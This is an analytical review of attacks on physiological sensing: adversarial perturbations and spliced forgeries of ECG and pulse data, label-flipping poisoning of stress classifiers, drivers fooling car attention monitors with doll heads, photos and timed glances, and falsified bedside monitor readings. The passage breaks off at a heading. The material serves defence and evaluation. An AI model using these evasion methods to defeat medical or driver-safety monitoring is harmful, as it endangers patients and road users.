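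Han and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a public 2017 competition, each between nine seconds and about a minute long and labelled as normal rhythm, AFib, another rhythm, or noise. A 13-layer network trained on 90% of the recordings classified 88% of the rest correctly, excluding the noise class. The researchers then altered the test recordings to try to make AFib look normal, because a missed diagnosis can lead to a stroke. For the other classes, they accepted any wrong label. The attack changed the label for 74% of the recordings that the network had originally classified correctly.

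Two specialists, one an expert in heart rhythms, then examined 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average, they put both recordings in the same diagnostic class for 246.5 of the pairs, so the alteration rarely changed what a doctor would conclude. In a second test, they tried to pick out the altered recording from each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with the jagged method and 62% with the smooth one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Han and colleagues call the smooth examples indistinguishable from the originals, which is slightly too strong, because the rhythm expert was right 65% of the time, an unusual score for someone only guessing. However, a doctor at work would not have the original for comparison.

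Successful perturbations were also common. Han and colleagues added random noise to altered recordings and smoothed the result, and the network still gave wrong answers for 87.6% of the examples they had attacked. When they joined the left half of one altered recording to the right half of another, the network could still misclassify the result. Defenders therefore cannot simply list the dangerous inputs and block them.

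The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, was an early demonstration on a fairly easy target. The attackers knew everything about the network, had each full recording in advance, and added the perturbation digitally. Sending the same change through a sensor in real time would be much harder. The network was also trained on only about 7,700 recordings. Larger models trained on far more data, such as Google's SensorFM, may have different weaknesses, so the 74% figure is a poor guide to how vulnerable they are.

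Later attacks need less knowledge of the classifier. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a boundary attack that uses only the classifier's output. It starts with a recording that already has the label the attacker wants and moves it towards the victim's recording while keeping that label. A filter keeps the result smooth. An outsider who can submit many recordings to a commercial service could use this attack, though a limit on submissions should slow it.

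### Defences, and attackers who know them

Adversarial training shows the model altered recordings with their correct labels. In its basic form, it solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. The inner step looks for the perturbation that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that error. Shao and colleagues mixed altered and unaltered recordings so that the model would also stay accurate on ordinary ones.

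Regularisation instead adds a penalty during training when small input changes can move the output a long way. One version, Jacobian regularisation, penalises steep slopes. Ma and Liang's version penalises the ratio

R = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) / |z|

which compares the largest possible shift with the correct label's score, z. In the earlier example the largest shift was 4.5. If z were 3, R would be 1.5 and a perturbation could wipe out the whole score. Training that lowered R to 0.5 would leave at least half of it.

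In defensive distillation, a second network learns from the first network's probabilities instead of fixed labels. A recording might carry the label "80% AFib, 20% other rhythm" rather than "AFib". The method can divide the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature flattens the slopes that an attacker uses to find a perturbation.

Shao and colleagues compared these defences using the same competition data and network design as Han and colleagues. Before the attack, accuracy was about 86% to 87% with or without a defence. They then tested each defence against the smooth attack by an unaware attacker, who computed the perturbations on an undefended network, and by an aware attacker, who computed them on the defended network.

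| Defence | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Ma and Liang's regularisation | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial training with distillation | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Jacobian regularisation seems to repair most of the damage done by an attacker who is unaware of the defence, but it doesn't help against one who knows about it. A test with an unaware attacker shows only whether the defended and undefended networks share the same weak points, and a defence can move these points without removing them. Attackers can find the new ones if they obtain a copy of the product or read how its maker protected it.

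These figures probably overstate how well adversarial training works, because Shao and colleagues trained and tested the defence with the same type of smooth perturbation. They also duplicated recordings from the rarer classes before dividing the data, so copies of one recording could appear in both the training and test sets. This could raise accuracy for every method, though it is less likely to explain the large differences between them. The poor result for distillation also needs some caution, because the default temperature in the experiments was 1, the ordinary setting, at which the slopes are no flatter than usual.

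Ma and Liang found a different ranking. They attacked each defended network directly, using a stronger attack than the one used in adversarial training. On the MIT-BIH heartbeats, their combined score rose from 44% without a defence to 80% with Jacobian regularisation, 86% with adversarial training and 89% with their own method. On a second dataset of 6,877 twelve-lead recordings, each of the three defences raised the score from 41% to about 79% or 80%. Jacobian regularisation may have done better in this study than in Shao and colleagues' because Ma and Liang tuned it for each dataset, whereas Shao and colleagues used a setting from earlier work.

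Smoothness also makes the attack less effective. On the twelve-lead data, the undefended network scored 73% against the smooth attack and 41% against the jagged one. The jagged attack may therefore be more dangerous when no person will look at the recording, as with most smartwatch ECGs.

No defence gave general protection. Adversarial training on the twelve-lead data worked only near the noise level used in training, and accuracy fell sharply above it. Training on large perturbations reduced accuracy on clean recordings, while training on very small ones had almost no effect. The defences also lengthened training, from about two hours to between 12 and 24 on that dataset.

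Han and colleagues suggest making models rely more on coarse features, such as the time between beats. Doctors use these features, and small perturbations barely change them. This seems sensible for AFib, where the timing is irregular. It would help less with conditions that appear only in fine details of the waveform.

### Another person's stress in a calm recording

An attacker can mislead a stress classifier without computing a perturbation. Xin, Phoha and Salekin (2022), in *Combating False Data Injection Attacks on Human-Centric Sensing Applications*, replaced parts of a calm person's pulse recording with recordings of other people under stress. This form of false data injection requires no knowledge of the victim or the classifier. In their example, a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder wears a wristband that sends raw data to a phone. An attacker alters the data in transit,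 making the patient appear to be under lasting stress, which leads a clinician to choose an unsuitable treatment.

Xin and colleagues divided the PPG recordings of the fifteen people in WESAD into 20-second windows. In each of five rounds, they trained the classifier on data from seven people and tested it on data from four others. It correctly identified 75% of stressed windows and misclassified 14% of calm ones as stressed.

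The researchers forged between 10% and 90% of each window, with and without smoothing at the joins. They also imagined an authentication system that would check whether the signal belongs to the wearer before the stress classifier receives it. They built such a system for walking movements recorded by phones, but not for the pulse.

| Share forged | Pulse windows classified as stress | Walking windows rejected by authentication | Forged pulse windows caught by the new detector |
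|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 9% | 97% |
| 30% | 27% | 27% | 98% |
| 50% | 42% | 56% | 98% |
| 60% | 54% | 68% | 98% |
| 90% | 77% | 85% | 97% |

These figures are for smoothed joins, and smoothing made little difference. Xin and colleagues conclude that forging 50% to 60% is best for the attacker, because forging less has little effect on the classifier and forging more alerts the authentication system. But this conclusion combines results from different sensors and different people, and no forged pulse recording had to pass both systems.

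A rough calculation suggests that the combined attack would be conspicuous. The calculation assumes that a pulse check works as well as the walking check and that its errors are independent of the stress classifier's. With 60% forged, 32% of windows would pass authentication and 54% of those would be classified as stress, or about 17% of all windows. Without an attack, 93% of calm windows would pass and 14% of those would be classified as stress, or 13% of the total. The attack would make the accepted data look far more stressful, but mainly because the system would reject two thirds of the recording, which would give a clinic that noticed good reason to check the wristband.

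The new detector, Siamese-MIL, checks whether one window contains signals from two people. It cuts the window into nine overlapping segments, and a neural network estimates whether the two segments in each of the 36 possible pairs come from the same person. If even one pair appears not to match, the detector flags the whole window.

This design can work even if the network misses many mismatches. If it recognises a mixed pair with probability p, and there are G mixed pairs whose errors are independent, the chance of missing the attack is

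(1 − p)ᴳ

When 10% of the walking data is forged, Xin and colleagues expect two contaminated segments, which form 14 mixed pairs with the seven clean ones. Their network recognised 46% of mixed pairs, so by the formula it should miss about 0.02% of attacks, but the measured rate was about 20%. The formula greatly overstates the protection because the pairs share segments and so tend to fail together.

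Detection was much better for the pulse, at 97% to 98% regardless of how much of the recording was forged. One reason may be that the forged parts came from stressed people and the genuine parts from calm ones. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that pulse signals differ clearly between high and low stress. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise a change of state instead of a change of person, and might flag a wearer who suddenly becomes frightened. The researchers do not report testing it on calm and stressed recordings joined from the same person, which would help to check this.

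The detector's false alarm rate for pulse data was 0.9%, or about 39 false alarms a day if it checked every 20-second window. A version for movement data took less than a quarter of a second per check on two ordinary Android phones, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The larger uncertainty comes from the small test group of four people. The study also tested windows individually, so it does not show how a clinician would interpret weeks of altered data.

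### Finding joins in an ECG

Forgeries are harder to detect when the genuine and forged parts come from people doing the same activity. Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025), in *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, recorded ECGs outside the clinic from 54 mostly young and healthy people as they sat, stood, bent over, climbed stairs, jumped, walked and ran. When the researchers inserted part of one person's ECG into another's, they matched the activity, so a detector could not detect the forgery from a change of activity.

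The researchers altered four-second ECG segments by combining recordings from two people in six patterns. The simplest joined half a segment from each person, while the most fragmented scattered ten short pieces of the second person's ECG through the first person's. They briefly blended the signals at each join to hide it. They then tested how well seven models could distinguish altered segments from clean ones. The best model, which combined a convolutional network with a transformer, averaged 99.45% accuracy.

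Surprisingly, the heavily fragmented forgeries were the easiest to detect. The best model correctly identified 98.5% of the segments when there was one join in the middle, and 99.9% or more when the two people alternated or ten pieces were scattered. Each extra piece adds joins, and clean segments had none, so the models may have been detecting the blending rather than a second person's heartbeat. Joining two recordings of the same person would again be a useful control, but the study does not report one. An attacker with a better blending method might evade detection much more often.

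The accuracy may also be too high, as in some tests of stress classifiers, because neighbouring segments overlapped by 30% and the same people may have appeared in both the training and test data. The study does not mention keeping them separate. The result is useful for a device that already has recordings of its owner, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy for a new customer.

Half of the test segments were forgeries, so the published precision and recall imply that the best model wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean segments. A watch that monitors continuously records 21,600 four-second segments a day, so this rate would produce about 110 false alarms a day even if nobody altered the recordings. The rate would be less of a problem for a cardiologist reviewing one suspicious recording for a court.

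The best model also needed almost fifteen times as many calculations as a plain convolutional network, which averaged 99.16%. The simpler network may be better for a battery-powered patch, although its results varied more between training runs.

When the attacker replaces an entire segment, there is no join inside it. For this case, Deshpande and colleagues propose a separate network that compares heartbeats to check the wearer's identity.

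### Corrupting the training data

In label flipping, a common form of data poisoning, the attacker changes the labels on training recordings but leaves the recordings themselves alone. Suppose 50 training windows show a moderately raised pulse, with 30 labelled "stressed" and 20 labelled "calm". A model would learn to classify such a pulse as stress. If the attacker relabels ten of the stressed windows as calm, the counts become 20 and 30, and the model would learn to classify the same pulse as calm. The attacker needs to change only a fifth of these labels because they targeted cases where the two groups overlap.

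In *Detection of Physiological Data Tampering Attacks with Quantum Machine Learning*, Onim and Thapliyal (2025) tested poisoning and adversarial perturbations on three small datasets. On stress recordings from 40 older adults, flipped labels reduced a classifier's accuracy from 81% to 44%, while perturbations reduced it only to 76%. They then compared an ordinary detector with one that uses a quantum circuit to measure the similarity between data points.

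| Attack | Data | Ordinary detector | Quantum detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Resting recordings, 22 people | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| Label flipping | Heart signals and sounds, 24 people | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| Label flipping | Stress, 40 people | 80.8% | 95.1% |
| Perturbation | Resting recordings, 22 people | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| Perturbation | Heart signals and sounds, 24 people | 69.0% | 60.1% |
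| Perturbation | Stress, 40 people | 59.0% | 46.0% |

Onim and Thapliyal conclude that the quantum detector handles perturbations slightly better, but in their results it did worse on all three datasets. Its advantage on flipped labels comes mostly from the stress data. That comparison is doubtful because the ordinary detector's 80.75% is identical to the paper's figure for the classifier's accuracy before any attack, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. For targeted poisoning, which aims to cause particular errors, the quantum detector did better on the heart data and worse on the stress data.

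The paper also calls its first dataset a resting ECG but describes it as EEG from 72 channels. The dataset has only one class, so it is unclear what flipping a label would mean. The quantum circuit had six qubits, few enough for an ordinary computer to simulate easily, so any benefit would have to come from how it compares data, not from extra computing power. The study is poor evidence that wearable makers need quantum computing to protect their data.

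*Trustworthy Stress Detection in Consumer Wearables* (2026) examines heavier contamination, using WESAD and DEAP, another public emotion dataset. With 40% of the training data contaminated, three standard types of classifier caught fewer than half of the stressed cases, and their average F1 score across classes dropped by up to 30%. The proposed defence removes outliers, generates artificial examples to rebuild the damaged stress class and retrains the model. The defence and a new network design together kept recall up to 20 to 25 percentage points higher under severe poisoning.

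Contaminating 40% of the training data is a useful stress test but an unlikely attack on a large company. In WESAD, 40% equals the data of six of the fifteen participants, but in a training set from 10,000 people it equals the data of 4,000. An insider who could change that much might find it easier to alter the finished model. Small projects are more exposed, as are watches that adapt to one wearer. If such a watch learns from its owner's answers to "Are you stressed?", the owner can flip any number of labels by answering falsely.

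Removing outliers could also do harm. Data from people whose bodies respond unusually to stress, perhaps because of illness or medication, may look poisoned. A filter that deletes this data would make the model even less accurate for these people. Tests on laboratory volunteers would probably not reveal the problem, because such groups include few people with unusual responses. The artificial replacements could make the problem worse, since they would resemble data from the people who remain.

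### Why not do something simpler?

One objection to this research is that anyone who can change the data could do harm more simply, by deleting the recording, replacing it with a stranger's or editing the diagnosis, without the effort of computing an invisible perturbation. This objection applies strongly to an outside attacker who has broken into a hospital's network and only wants to cause damage.

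Smooth perturbations may be useful to people who can alter a recording but not the decision based on it. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that wearers might alter their own ECG to hide a heart condition from an employer or support a false insurance claim, among other reasons. Han and colleagues add the possibility of biasing a clinical trial. Suppose an insurer's model screens an applicant's ECG and a doctor checks a sample of the recordings. The applicant cannot edit the model's answer. A stranger's ECG might not match earlier recordings, and a missing recording would prompt questions. A smooth perturbation leaves the applicant's own heartbeat in place, so it could mislead the model without alarming the doctor.

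Even then, the applicant would need to know the insurer's model or be able to submit many trial recordings. Few applicants could do this alone, but others might buy software from someone who can. An insider at the insurer or the model's manufacturer is better placed and could test a perturbation privately. The insider might also prefer altering the recording to changing the diagnosis in a database, where a log could record the edit.

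For most wearers, submitting an old recording would be easier than altering a new one. Someone who wants to hide a new rhythm disorder could submit their own ECG from before it began. That recording has no perturbation or splice and comes from the right person, so detectors for altered ECGs would have no alteration to detect. Exposing the substitution would require proof of when the device made the recording. Cryptography can provide that proof only if the wearer cannot tamper with the device that signs the recording.

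## Drivers who deceive their own attention monitors

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on a motorway, but only while a human supervises them. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, calls this Level 2 automation. A monitor checks that the driver is paying attention and gives an alert if not. Some drivers try to deceive the monitor so that they can use the automation without supervising it. Like wearers who fake their own pulse, they own the sensor and can practise as often as they like. The fake pulses and brain waves described earlier were produced in laboratories, but online shops sell tools for deceiving attention monitors, and drivers report using them on public roads.

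### Hands and eyes

AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), a road test by the American motoring association, distinguishes two designs. An indirect system monitors only the steering wheel, either by measuring torque, the twisting force of a hand on the wheel, or through touch sensors in the rim. A direct system uses a camera to estimate which way the driver's head and eyes are turned.

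Both designs infer attention indirectly, one from hands on the wheel and the other from gaze. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or look at the road while thinking about something else. Gaze is still the better clue, because a driver who is looking away will miss a hazard. Automation also makes lapses in attention more likely. AAA cites research in which drivers responded significantly more slowly with the automation on, and the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that performance suffers from too little stimulation as well as too much.

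### From wheel weights to cabin cameras

The first products for deceiving Teslas were weights that imitated a hand on the wheel. Fleishman reported in *Device That Fools Tesla’s Autopilot Is in Government’s Crosshairs* (2018) that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took action on 19 June 2018 against a device called Autopilot Buddy. NHTSA has authority over such accessories because it treats them as motor vehicle equipment. The seller advertised the device as a way to reduce "nagging" by the car. NHTSA (2018) ordered the company to certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution in the US.

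Copies stayed on the market, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads*. Consumer Reports engineers later showed that a Tesla would drive with nobody in the driver's seat, and the organisation called for monitors that check that a driver is present and looking at the road, such as General Motors' infrared camera.

Tesla responded by beginning to use the cabin camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. The electric-car site InsideEVs, citing an account that tracks Tesla's software, reported that the cars could now also recognise a device pulling on the wheel. Drivers who used one could collect "strikes" and lose access to the automation.

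### A road test of four cars

AAA compared two cars that monitored drivers with infrared cameras, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, to two that monitored only the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. The Tesla had a cabin camera, but its software did not yet use it for monitoring. Four researchers took turns driving for ten minutes at a time on a California toll road, by day and by night, at 63 miles per hour. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic, and a second car drove ahead as a buffer.

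The drivers took their hands off the wheel and either kept their head up and lowered their eyes, or turned both head and eyes down towards the centre console. At each alert they looked up and held the wheel for about five seconds, then went back to being inattentive. In a third stretch they tried to prevent alerts altogether. They used only their hands, heads and eyes, without any devices. AAA does not publish their methods.

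| Average | Wheel only | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Time between alerts, simple inattention | 57 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time between alerts, deliberate evasion | 339 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Distance covered in that time at 65 mph, deliberate evasion | 6.1 miles | 2.4 miles |

The cameras were about eight times as fast as the wheel sensors at noticing simple inattention, but only two and a half times as fast when the driver was trying to evade them. AAA also reports the share of time for which drivers were engaged. As each alert produced five seconds of attention, this share is roughly

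engaged share = 5 / (5 + d)

where d is the average number of seconds between alerts. That gives 42% with a camera and 8% without, in line with the fivefold difference that AAA reports. Under deliberate evasion the shares fall to about 4% and 1%. AAA chose the five seconds itself, so the percentages are useful for comparing systems but do not estimate how attentive real drivers are.

The 339-second figure may be too low, because some drivers of the wheel-only cars finished a whole ten-minute stretch without an alert, and the test could not measure longer gaps. In three of the four cars, drivers evaded the monitor more successfully at night than by day. AAA attributes this to practice rather than darkness, since light had made no difference when drivers were simply inattentive. Every alert makes this learning easier by showing the driver which behaviour to avoid.

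In an earlier test, AAA had found that cars with this kind of automation ran into some problem every eight miles on average. If problems occur at random, the chance of at least one during a gap between alerts is

1 − e^(−distance / 8)

or about 26% over 2.4 miles and 53% over 6.1 miles. Both figures are probably too high for a quiet toll road, because AAA found that the automation performed most consistently on open freeways. The drivers of the camera cars also had to glance at the road now and then to avoid an alert, so they were not completely unaware of their surroundings.

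These glances fall between spoofing and misinterpretation. The camera accurately recorded a real face turning to the road, but the software then wrongly treated a well-timed glance as evidence of supervision. The driver had glanced at the road to cause that error.

### Plastic heads, photographs and small screens

Wired first reported in June 2026 that drivers in China were showing Tesla's cabin camera a plastic doll's head, according to newmobility.news' *Chinese Tesla drivers defeat safety camera with fake $30 plastic heads* (2026). Some of the heads resemble celebrities such as the actor Dwayne Johnson. Attack of the Fanboy's *Tesla's driver-monitoring system are treating miniature plastic doll heads as real humans* lists other fakes from Wired's report, including photographs, prints that seem to blink when the viewing angle changes, and small screens that play a video of a moving face.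 All of these are presentation attacks, like the artificial pulse.

The evidence that they work comes almost entirely from people who use or sell them. An anonymous Model 3 owner said that a head had worked for about 250 miles of a 400-mile trip, with up to 30 minutes between interruptions while he ate sunflower seeds or filmed. A seller claimed that the screens had an error rate of zero, but apparently published no test. In July, Gatollari's *Man Turns On Full Self-Driving In His Tesla* described a Model Y driver who said in a video that a photograph of himself was enough. It also mentions a 2022 Reddit post that claimed the same for a printed image.

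Several people on different continents have reported similar results, so the camera probably accepts some fakes some of the time. The success rate is unknown, because drivers whose trick fails or whose car locks them out have less reason to post a video, and neither Electrek nor Gatollari reports a controlled test. A useful test would count the alerts for the same inattentive driver with and without the fake, on the same road and with the same software version.

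It would also have to be repeated after each update, because Tesla keeps changing the rules. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the company switched on distraction monitoring in China in October 2025, then warned owners that the automation would stop working if something blocked the camera. A fake face avoids this shutdown because the software still detects a face. Drivers who ignore alerts can lose the automation for a week.

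Under Tesla's manual, which Gatollari quotes, any attempt to get around the monitor violates the terms of use, and the company may permanently disable the feature in response. Gatollari's publication asked Tesla for comment, but neither his article nor Electrek's contains a reply or mentions a software change aimed at the fakes. The penalties depend on detection, so a fake that works well also protects its owner from punishment.

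Electrek reports that NHTSA has identified 80 traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, including driving through red lights, and is investigating 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek does not link any of these violations to a fake head, but a supervising driver is supposed to catch such errors. Unlike a wearer who fakes his own pulse, a driver who deceives the monitor also endangers passengers and other road users, who have no say in the risk.

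### Telling a driver from a doll

The Czech Auto.cz report *Řidiči přechytračují kamery hlídající pozornost* cites experts who criticise Tesla's monitor for lacking the liveness detection found in ordinary phones. Several methods can check that a face belongs to a live person, and each detects some fakes better than others.

The simplest way to check for a live face is to wait for a blink or another small facial movement. This catches a plastic head or an ordinary photograph, but a video will show blinks, and a print that changes with the viewing angle may appear to blink.

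Depth is a second clue. A single image does not directly show a face's size or distance, but two cameras, or one sensor that times how long its own light takes to return, can measure how far away each part of the face is. This exposes photographs and screens because they are flat. A moulded head has a nose and cheeks in roughly the right proportions, so the software would also have to check its size and position.

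Infrared cameras can help distinguish a real face from a picture of one because skin, ink and plastic reflect infrared light differently. An ordinary screen emits hardly any infrared, so a face shown on it may disappear from an infrared image. One Reddit commenter quoted by Gatollari is confident that Ford's and General Motors' infrared cameras resist printed images. That is plausible, but AAA's test cannot confirm it, because the researchers tried to deceive the two cars with infrared cameras using only their own faces.

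The most demanding check is whether the face belongs to the person in the seat. Electrek calls for Tesla to compare the face with the pose of the body. A head should sit on shoulders, turn when they turn, and sway a moment after the car brakes or enters a bend. A fake fixed to the car would move with the car. The comparison needs a camera that can see most of the driver and software that treats a face without a body as a fault.

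Even perfect liveness detection would not have stopped AAA's researchers, because the monitors were watching real faces. To catch them, a monitor would have to assess whether the driver's pattern of glances suits the traffic, for instance by checking whether the driver looks up when the car ahead brakes. This is harder than recognising plastic, and drivers with good peripheral vision or an unusual way of scanning the road might fail the check while paying full attention.

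### False warnings for honest drivers

Liveness detection is harder in a car than on a phone. A phone checks for about a second while its owner holds still and faces it, and an owner it wrongly rejects can try again or type a code. A car has to keep checking for the whole trip, in changing light and while the driver is busy with other things, so even a low error rate leads to many errors, as it would for a pulse check on a watch.

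Blinking illustrates the trade-off between speed and false warnings. Suppose a driver blinks at random moments, r times a minute on average. The chance of no blink at all in t minutes is

e^(−rt)

If a driver blinks ten times a minute on average, the chance of no blink in a 30-second wait is about 0.7%. With 120 of these periods in an hour, the driver would get a false warning roughly every 75 minutes. Waiting a full minute reduces that to one in about 370 hours, but lets a fake pass for longer. Even then, a driver who blinks four times a minute would get about one false warning an hour. These figures are only rough estimates because real blinks are not perfectly random.

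Sunglasses can hide the eyes completely, and Attack of the Fanboy reports that some drivers have worn them for that purpose. Most people wear them just to see in bright sun, so a monitor that rejects sunglasses would penalise ordinary drivers when they need them. A monitor that accepts them loses its best evidence of whether the driver is paying attention. It could rely on head direction instead, or prompt the driver to keep a hand on the wheel until the eyes are visible again.

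Even without glasses, low sun on the driver's face modestly delayed the alerts of both camera systems in AAA's test when only the eyes had moved. It had no significant effect when the whole head had turned, which suggests that head direction is the more robust measurement. But a system that tracked only head direction would miss a driver who keeps their head up while looking down at a phone. Posture also affects head direction, because a driver who slouches or leans on the door holds their head at an unusual angle while watching the road.

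Eye shape affects systems that detect drowsiness from the gap between the eyelids. If the software counts an eye as closing when the gap drops below 4 millimetres, a driver whose usual gap is 10 millimetres would have to close the eye by 60% to trigger it, while one whose usual gap is 6 millimetres would have to close it by only a third. Measuring the gap as a share of each driver's usual gap would treat the two alike. The system would then have to measure the usual gap on a live, alert face, because a baseline taken from a tired driver or a fake face would be useless.

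A strict monitor's errors can also lead drivers to deceive it. Gatollari describes Tesla's monitoring as widely detested, and a driver who gets a warning for wearing sunglasses may decide that the monitor is broken and that fooling it is a reasonable fix. AAA saw a benefit in making evasion tiresome, because drivers may decide that paying attention is less work. That argument applies to the glances and wheel movements in AAA's test, but not to a plastic head, which takes no effort once it is in place.

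The car's response after a warning deserves as much care as the detector. In AAA's tests, cars that monitored the driver with a camera issued dozens of alerts in ten minutes but kept the automation on, partly because the researchers reacted to each alert. AAA recommends switching the automation off for the rest of the drive after too many alerts. An abrupt switch-off would be dangerous if the driver is asleep, so the car would have to keep control until a person takes over, or slow down and stop safely.

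### What the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1313* (2024) banned devices that interfere with driver monitoring. The ban took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the California DMV's notice to the car trade, *Driver Monitoring Defeat Devices* (2024). It covers monitors for automation at Level 2 and above. A violation is an infraction, a minor offence.

The law places a broad prohibition on vehicles and a narrower one on people. No vehicle may carry a device that is designed or marketed to interfere with the monitor, or that is "being used for" this purpose. The last phrase covers everyday objects such as a photograph. People may not use, buy, possess, make, sell or advertise a device that interferes with the monitor, but only if it is "specifically designed" to do so. Electrek reports that sellers of doll heads call them "travel companions" and "dashboard decorations".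 A seller in California might use such a label to argue that the product has another purpose, but the driver who installed it would still be breaking the law.

Neither prohibition would stop someone who evades the monitor without a device, as AAA's researchers did. The law's exemptions include manufacturers with a testing permit, repairs, and modifications for disabled drivers. It does not explicitly exempt independent researchers, who may need an exemption to measure on Californian roads how often a camera accepts a fake.

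European rules apply to the monitor instead. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) sets the technical requirements, which have applied to newly approved models since July 2024. A camera monitors the driver for inattention, and the rules for the audible alert depend on the car's speed, according to the French government's information site Service-Public. In March 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a text based on the EU's. Its title, as given in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new type-approval regulation* (2026), refers to detecting prolonged distraction of the driver's "visual focus" and issuing warnings.

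A camera could detect every real lapse in attention and still mistake a plastic face for an attentive driver, and an approval test would reveal this only if it included fakes. The EU's requirement also puts monitors in cars whose drivers did not choose automation. Those drivers have less to gain from deceiving the monitor because they still have to steer, but frequent false warnings could give them a reason to try.

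The United States has dealt with impairment, such as drunkenness, separately from distraction. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directed NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA asked for public comment on the options in January 2024 but did not issue a final rule by the law's first deadline that November. Errors would have worse consequences here than in distraction monitoring. If a system wrongly stopped 1% of sober trips, someone who drives twice a day would be stranded about seven times a year. A drunk driver would also have a much stronger reason to show the camera a picture of someone else's face, because the car would otherwise not start.

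## Falsified bedside readings and the limits of anomaly detection

Drivers who deceive an attention monitor know that its reading is false, but a false reading in a hospital can deceive everyone who might object to it, because the patient may be unconscious and the nurse may be watching a screen at the other end of the ward. A common proposal for catching such readings is anomaly detection, which flags data that differ from the patterns a model has learned. It works well against crude falsifications but badly against an attacker replaying a genuine recording from a few minutes earlier, because nothing in that recording is abnormal.

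### Monitors that outsiders could reach

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000. This Chinese-made bedside monitor displays a patient's ECG, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), an outsider could take over one monitor, or every vulnerable monitor on a network at once, and corrupt the data. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) adds that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to the vital signs it displays.

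The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths. CISA's technical advisory *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* rates the most serious flaw 9.3 out of 10 but mentions no known attack. This is only modestly reassuring, because CISA also found that the monitor lacks the logs a hospital would need to know what software the device was running.

The security company Claroty disputed part of the warning, concluding in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that the flaw is most likely an insecure design rather than a deliberate backdoor. SecurityWeek's *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare* reports that the operator's manual lists the network address that had aroused suspicion. Claroty still took control of a monitor in a demonstration, and it recommends replacing the devices unless the manufacturer changes the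 software.

Researchers had falsified vital signs on hospital equipment years earlier. McAfee's *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds* describes one such attack by the security company's research team, which presented it at a hacker conference in August 2018, according to DEF CON's *80 to 0 in under 5 seconds* (2018). The team bought a bedside monitor and a matching central station, where staff watch several patients at once. They changed the heart rate on the central station's display, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Both machines dated from the mid-2000s, and the attacker had to be on the same network, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *McAfee finds data security 'weakness' in medical monitoring systems* (2018). The demonstration shows that the attack was possible on that equipment but is weak evidence about newer systems.

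The FDA advises staff to look for inconsistencies between the vital signs on a Contec monitor and the patient's actual condition. A nurse at the bedside can check the patient's pulse by hand, which no one on the network can falsify, but someone at a central station cannot make that check. Contec's eventual remedy, a software patch that the FDA announced in July 2025, removes all networking from the monitor. This prevents remote attacks but also ends remote monitoring, so a patient who deteriorates while alone depends on someone hearing the alarm.

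### A benchmark with a known original

Hospitals that need networked monitors want software that recognises false data. Testing it is difficult because real attacks are rare and staging one on a patient would be dangerous. Even a recording of a real attack would contain only the falsified signal, so nobody could tell whether the alarm would have sounded without the attack.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins avoid this problem by inserting attacks into genuine recordings. Their benchmark, IoMT-SecAlarmBench, uses data from a public 2015 competition. Each recording lasts about five minutes and contains an alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm, which experts had judged true or false. Of the 750 intensive-care recordings, 627 include both ECG and PPG, and 396 of those contain false alarms.

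The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows, with a new one starting every five seconds. They selected 1,173 clean windows from before the alarms and inserted dozens of different attacks into each, keeping the original every time. If g is an alarm rule, x the clean window and x′ the altered one, the effect of an attack follows from two answers:

g(x) = 0 and g(x′) = 1: the attack created an alarm

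g(x) = 1 and g(x′) = 0: the attack suppressed an alarm

The benchmark includes three kinds of attack. A replay attack overwrites the current signal with two seconds copied from earlier in the patient's recording or from another patient's. False data injection adds invented values that stay within a plausible range, in the form of a brief spike, a frozen reading, a gradual drift or a constant offset. An out-of-range attack pushes the signal beyond that range. The benchmark calls this last kind "spoofing", but it is a form of tampering because the attacker changes the data after measurement.

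The attacker also has one of three levels of access. At the lowest, the attacker controls either the ECG or the PPG, while the other signal stays genuine. At the second, the attacker controls both but alters each separately. At the highest, the attacker controls both and keeps them consistent, for example by replaying the same past moment in both. This attacker can also stretch or compress both signals together, which makes the heart appear to beat more slowly or quickly.

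### What the detectors caught

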